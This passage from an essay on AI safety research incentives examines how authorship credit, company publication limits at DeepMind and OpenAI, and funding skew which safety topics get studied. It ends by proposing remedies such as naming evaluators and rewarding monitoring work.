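In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They sorted the papers into 11 categories by reading titles and abstracts, and used a language model to check their choices.

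Thirty-one papers were about using human feedback to train models, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Together they made up 63% of the total. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on "model organisms", which are models deliberately built with flaws such as deceptiveness so that people can study them. They found none on dangers from several AI systems interacting or on controlling a model that may be working against its developer. These figures describe the field as of mid-2024.

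To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues considered companies' reputations, regulation and whether research makes products more useful. Human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. They did not examine individual credit, but noted that interpretability suits universities because it lends itself to papers and doesn't require the largest models. That is consistent with the idea that credit attracts people, although not needing the largest models would be enough to explain why interpretability suits universities.

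For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They split each paper's count among its authors' institutions.

They then searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once people are using a model, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI covered these topics, compared with 6% of the universities'. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones concerned effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed moderating and filtering what models produce.

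Companies run filters every day, so the small number of papers on filtering doesn't mean that they neglect it. Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. Both studies therefore miss much of the work that brings its authors the least credit, and their counts don't show whether nobody does a kind of work or people do it without publishing it. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words.

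AI safety research has grown, but its coverage remains uneven. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that the leading AI venues published more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of their total, up from about 600 (9%) in 2022. Only ten of the roughly 18,000 papers these venues published in 2025 dealt with threats to people's minds, such as addiction or the loss of skills. Together with the earlier count by Strauss and colleagues, these figures make it likely that the gap in coverage is real.

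*Whose Safety?* (2026) traces how the mix of topics changed between 2020 and 2025:

- Work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%.
- Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%.
- Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an intelligent agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

The early percentages may be based on very few papers, since the 2020 figures are consistent with a total as small as 34. *Whose Safety?* links the shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and defend. An attack on a well-known chatbot also makes a clear, quick paper, so credit may have contributed to the shift, but the count can't distinguish between these two causes.

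Where researchers need to publish can also affect what they study. Almost half of the AI ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while papers at two conferences that specialise in ethics and society are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Someone who needs a NeurIPS paper to get a job therefore has a reason to choose privacy. But the difference may also arise because people who already study privacy send their papers to NeurIPS and ICML.

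### What companies let researchers publish

A researcher earns no public credit for a paper that her employer blocks. In the example with two problems, suppose that B is worth 9 instead of 6. A researcher working on it alone would expect 4.5, so one of the two would choose it without any extra reward. But if the company allowed only 80% of results on B to be published, she would expect 3.6, less than the 3.75 she could expect by staying on A. Even a modest risk of refusal can drive people away from a topic that the company hasn't forbidden.

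Google DeepMind has delayed some generative AI papers by six months since 2025. According to the *Financial Times* report that revealed this, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the publication rules affected criticism as well as trade secrets.

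DeepMind still publishes many papers. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues credited Google and DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI, more than any university in their sample. They found that its output dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, before the *Financial Times* reported the new rules. They suggest that competition and the company's shift toward its Gemini products both contributed.

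A dispute over DeepMind's employment contracts became public in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees are challenging clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it doesn't enforce these clauses against people who have left, and that new recruits now get different contracts. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too. They say they want to be able to discuss the risks of AI publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google's assurance helps, but someone deciding whether to speak would be safer if her own contract were changed.

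The best-documented complaint at OpenAI concerns economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a *Wired* report that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as those on jobs AI might replace. At least two employees left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, told colleagues that the team was in effect becoming OpenAI's advocacy arm. According to beSpacific, *Wired* relied on four anonymous sources. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, also cited limits on publishing as a reason for leaving in 2024.

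OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes OpenAI's statement that the team does rigorous analysis, including of where AI disrupts society. In an internal memo, the company argued that it should still discuss "hard subjects" but that people also expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world.

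OpenAI has since published some unflattering results. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's own research had found that AI use did not correlate with revenue per employee and that overall use within companies had stopped growing in late 2025. OpenAI now also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. This counts against the claim that OpenAI suppresses all bad news, but outsiders can't tell how many papers it turned down because they see only the ones that appear.

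In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who, it said, had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). CBS News reported that the researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defended it as a response to a "breach of trust". Both could be right, since a justified dismissal can still frighten other people.

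### Is credit really the cause?

No published study isolates the effect of authorship on which safety problems people choose. The counts record topics and employers but don't compare similar researchers who could expect different amounts of credit for the same work. At least four other factors could explain the gaps.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies prefer research that improves their products and avoid findings that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. They also blame a philosophy that puts catastrophic risks ahead of everyday harms. Commercial motives can explain why human feedback gets so much attention and addiction so little, but they don't easily explain why universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglect the same topics. Only 6% of university papers covered the neglected topics, compared with 4% of company papers.

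University researchers may have reason to publish on models in use, but they publish little, partly because companies keep the records of how people use their models and outsiders rarely see them. Companies have little reason to publish, which helps explain why they publish even less despite having the records.

**Funding and computing power.** A university team or fellowship tends to study what its funders will pay for. Inside a company, safety researchers also have to compete for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that is assumed, not measured, to give 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model illustrates that extra computing power for safety has to come from another use, whatever credit the people involved might gain. But a shortage of chips can't explain a lack of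 replications that need only a small, freely available model.

A company may do safety work and keep it private. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing some methods helps rivals or attackers, and that employees may not want to bother writing a paper. This explanation fits monitoring and filters especially well. Credit may still play a part, since someone who expected more recognition might write the paper.

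Replications could provide a fairer test of whether credit affects which safety work gets done. Many need no private data, cost little and threaten no product, so if they are scarce in AI safety, credit is a more likely reason. Delaney and colleagues sorted papers by topic, so their categories don't show how many were replications.

A better test would track what happens after a company changes its rules on credit. Suppose one company began naming the people behind each evaluation in its system cards, while a similar company did not. If the number of researchers volunteering for evaluations rose by 15% at the first company and 5% at the second, the difference of ten percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of giving credit. Companies have changed their contributor lists several times, but they usually changed their products and level of secrecy around the same time, so those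 cases would be hard to interpret. The test would also require companies to share records of who asked to work on what.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to credit people by name for their work on evaluations. A system card could list who designed each test, who ran it and who checked the result, so that they could show the work to other employers. Companies might object that rivals would recruit these people, but many of them are already named on research papers. Naming people would help less with monitoring, which often produces nothing that is published.

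A stronger remedy, used in particle physics, is to make people earn authorship through service. An AI company could require several months of monitoring or incident work before someone could join the author list of its model reports. In the two-problem example, a researcher on B expects 0.75 less credit than if she stayed on A. She would move to B for a reward worth more than that if she were guaranteed it whether or not she solved B. Rewarding service suits monitoring because good monitoring may find nothing, but someone who ignores every alert would earn the same reward.

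However, a place on a list of 500 names may not be worth 0.75, since under fractional counting it is worth 0.2% of a paper. ATLAS and CMS make service attractive because nearly all their papers carry the full author list, so members have few other ways to publish the collaboration's physics. Besides rewarding service, they reduce the reward for competing work, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's second method. An AI company that copied them fully would have to give up first-author papers. That would hurt junior researchers, who need those papers most.

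A milder version would keep the small bylines but require everyone who wants to lead papers to spend, say, two months a year on monitoring or on checking colleagues' results. The people who design safety methods would then see how those methods fail in practice. A manager would still have to judge whether they did the monitoring or checking well.

Alternatively, a company could make monitoring a separate job, with secure pay and its own path to promotion. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing tasks, and means that the same person no longer has to split their time between monitoring and papers. The risk is that the job comes to have lower status and good researchers leave it as soon as they can. A public contribution statement would help those who stay.

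Credit for negative results and unfinished ideas has to come early. *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen, 2017) models scientists who race through the stages of a project and can share each stage's result or keep it secret. If each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, the only stable outcome is for everyone to share results as soon as they have them. In AI safety, forum posts could earn researchers this early credit because they are quick to write and dated. But hiring committees and later authors would have to treat the posts as real contributions. Heesen's model also leaves out employers, whose permission AI safety researchers may need before they share.

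Funders can support topics that companies don't reward and that don't advance researchers' careers. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money or effort. A grant for one of these topics works like the extra credit for problem B, and it can also overshoot if every funder chooses the same neglected topic.

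These measures help little if a company can block publication. A company could promise to approve safety papers within a fixed time, such as 30 days, unless publication would give attackers or rivals specific help. It could also promise to explain any refusal to an outside reviewer. For research on models in use, Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited access to companies' records and giving auditors more access, with legal protection for both sides. The academics could then study harms that a company has little reason to publicise and publish the results under their own names.
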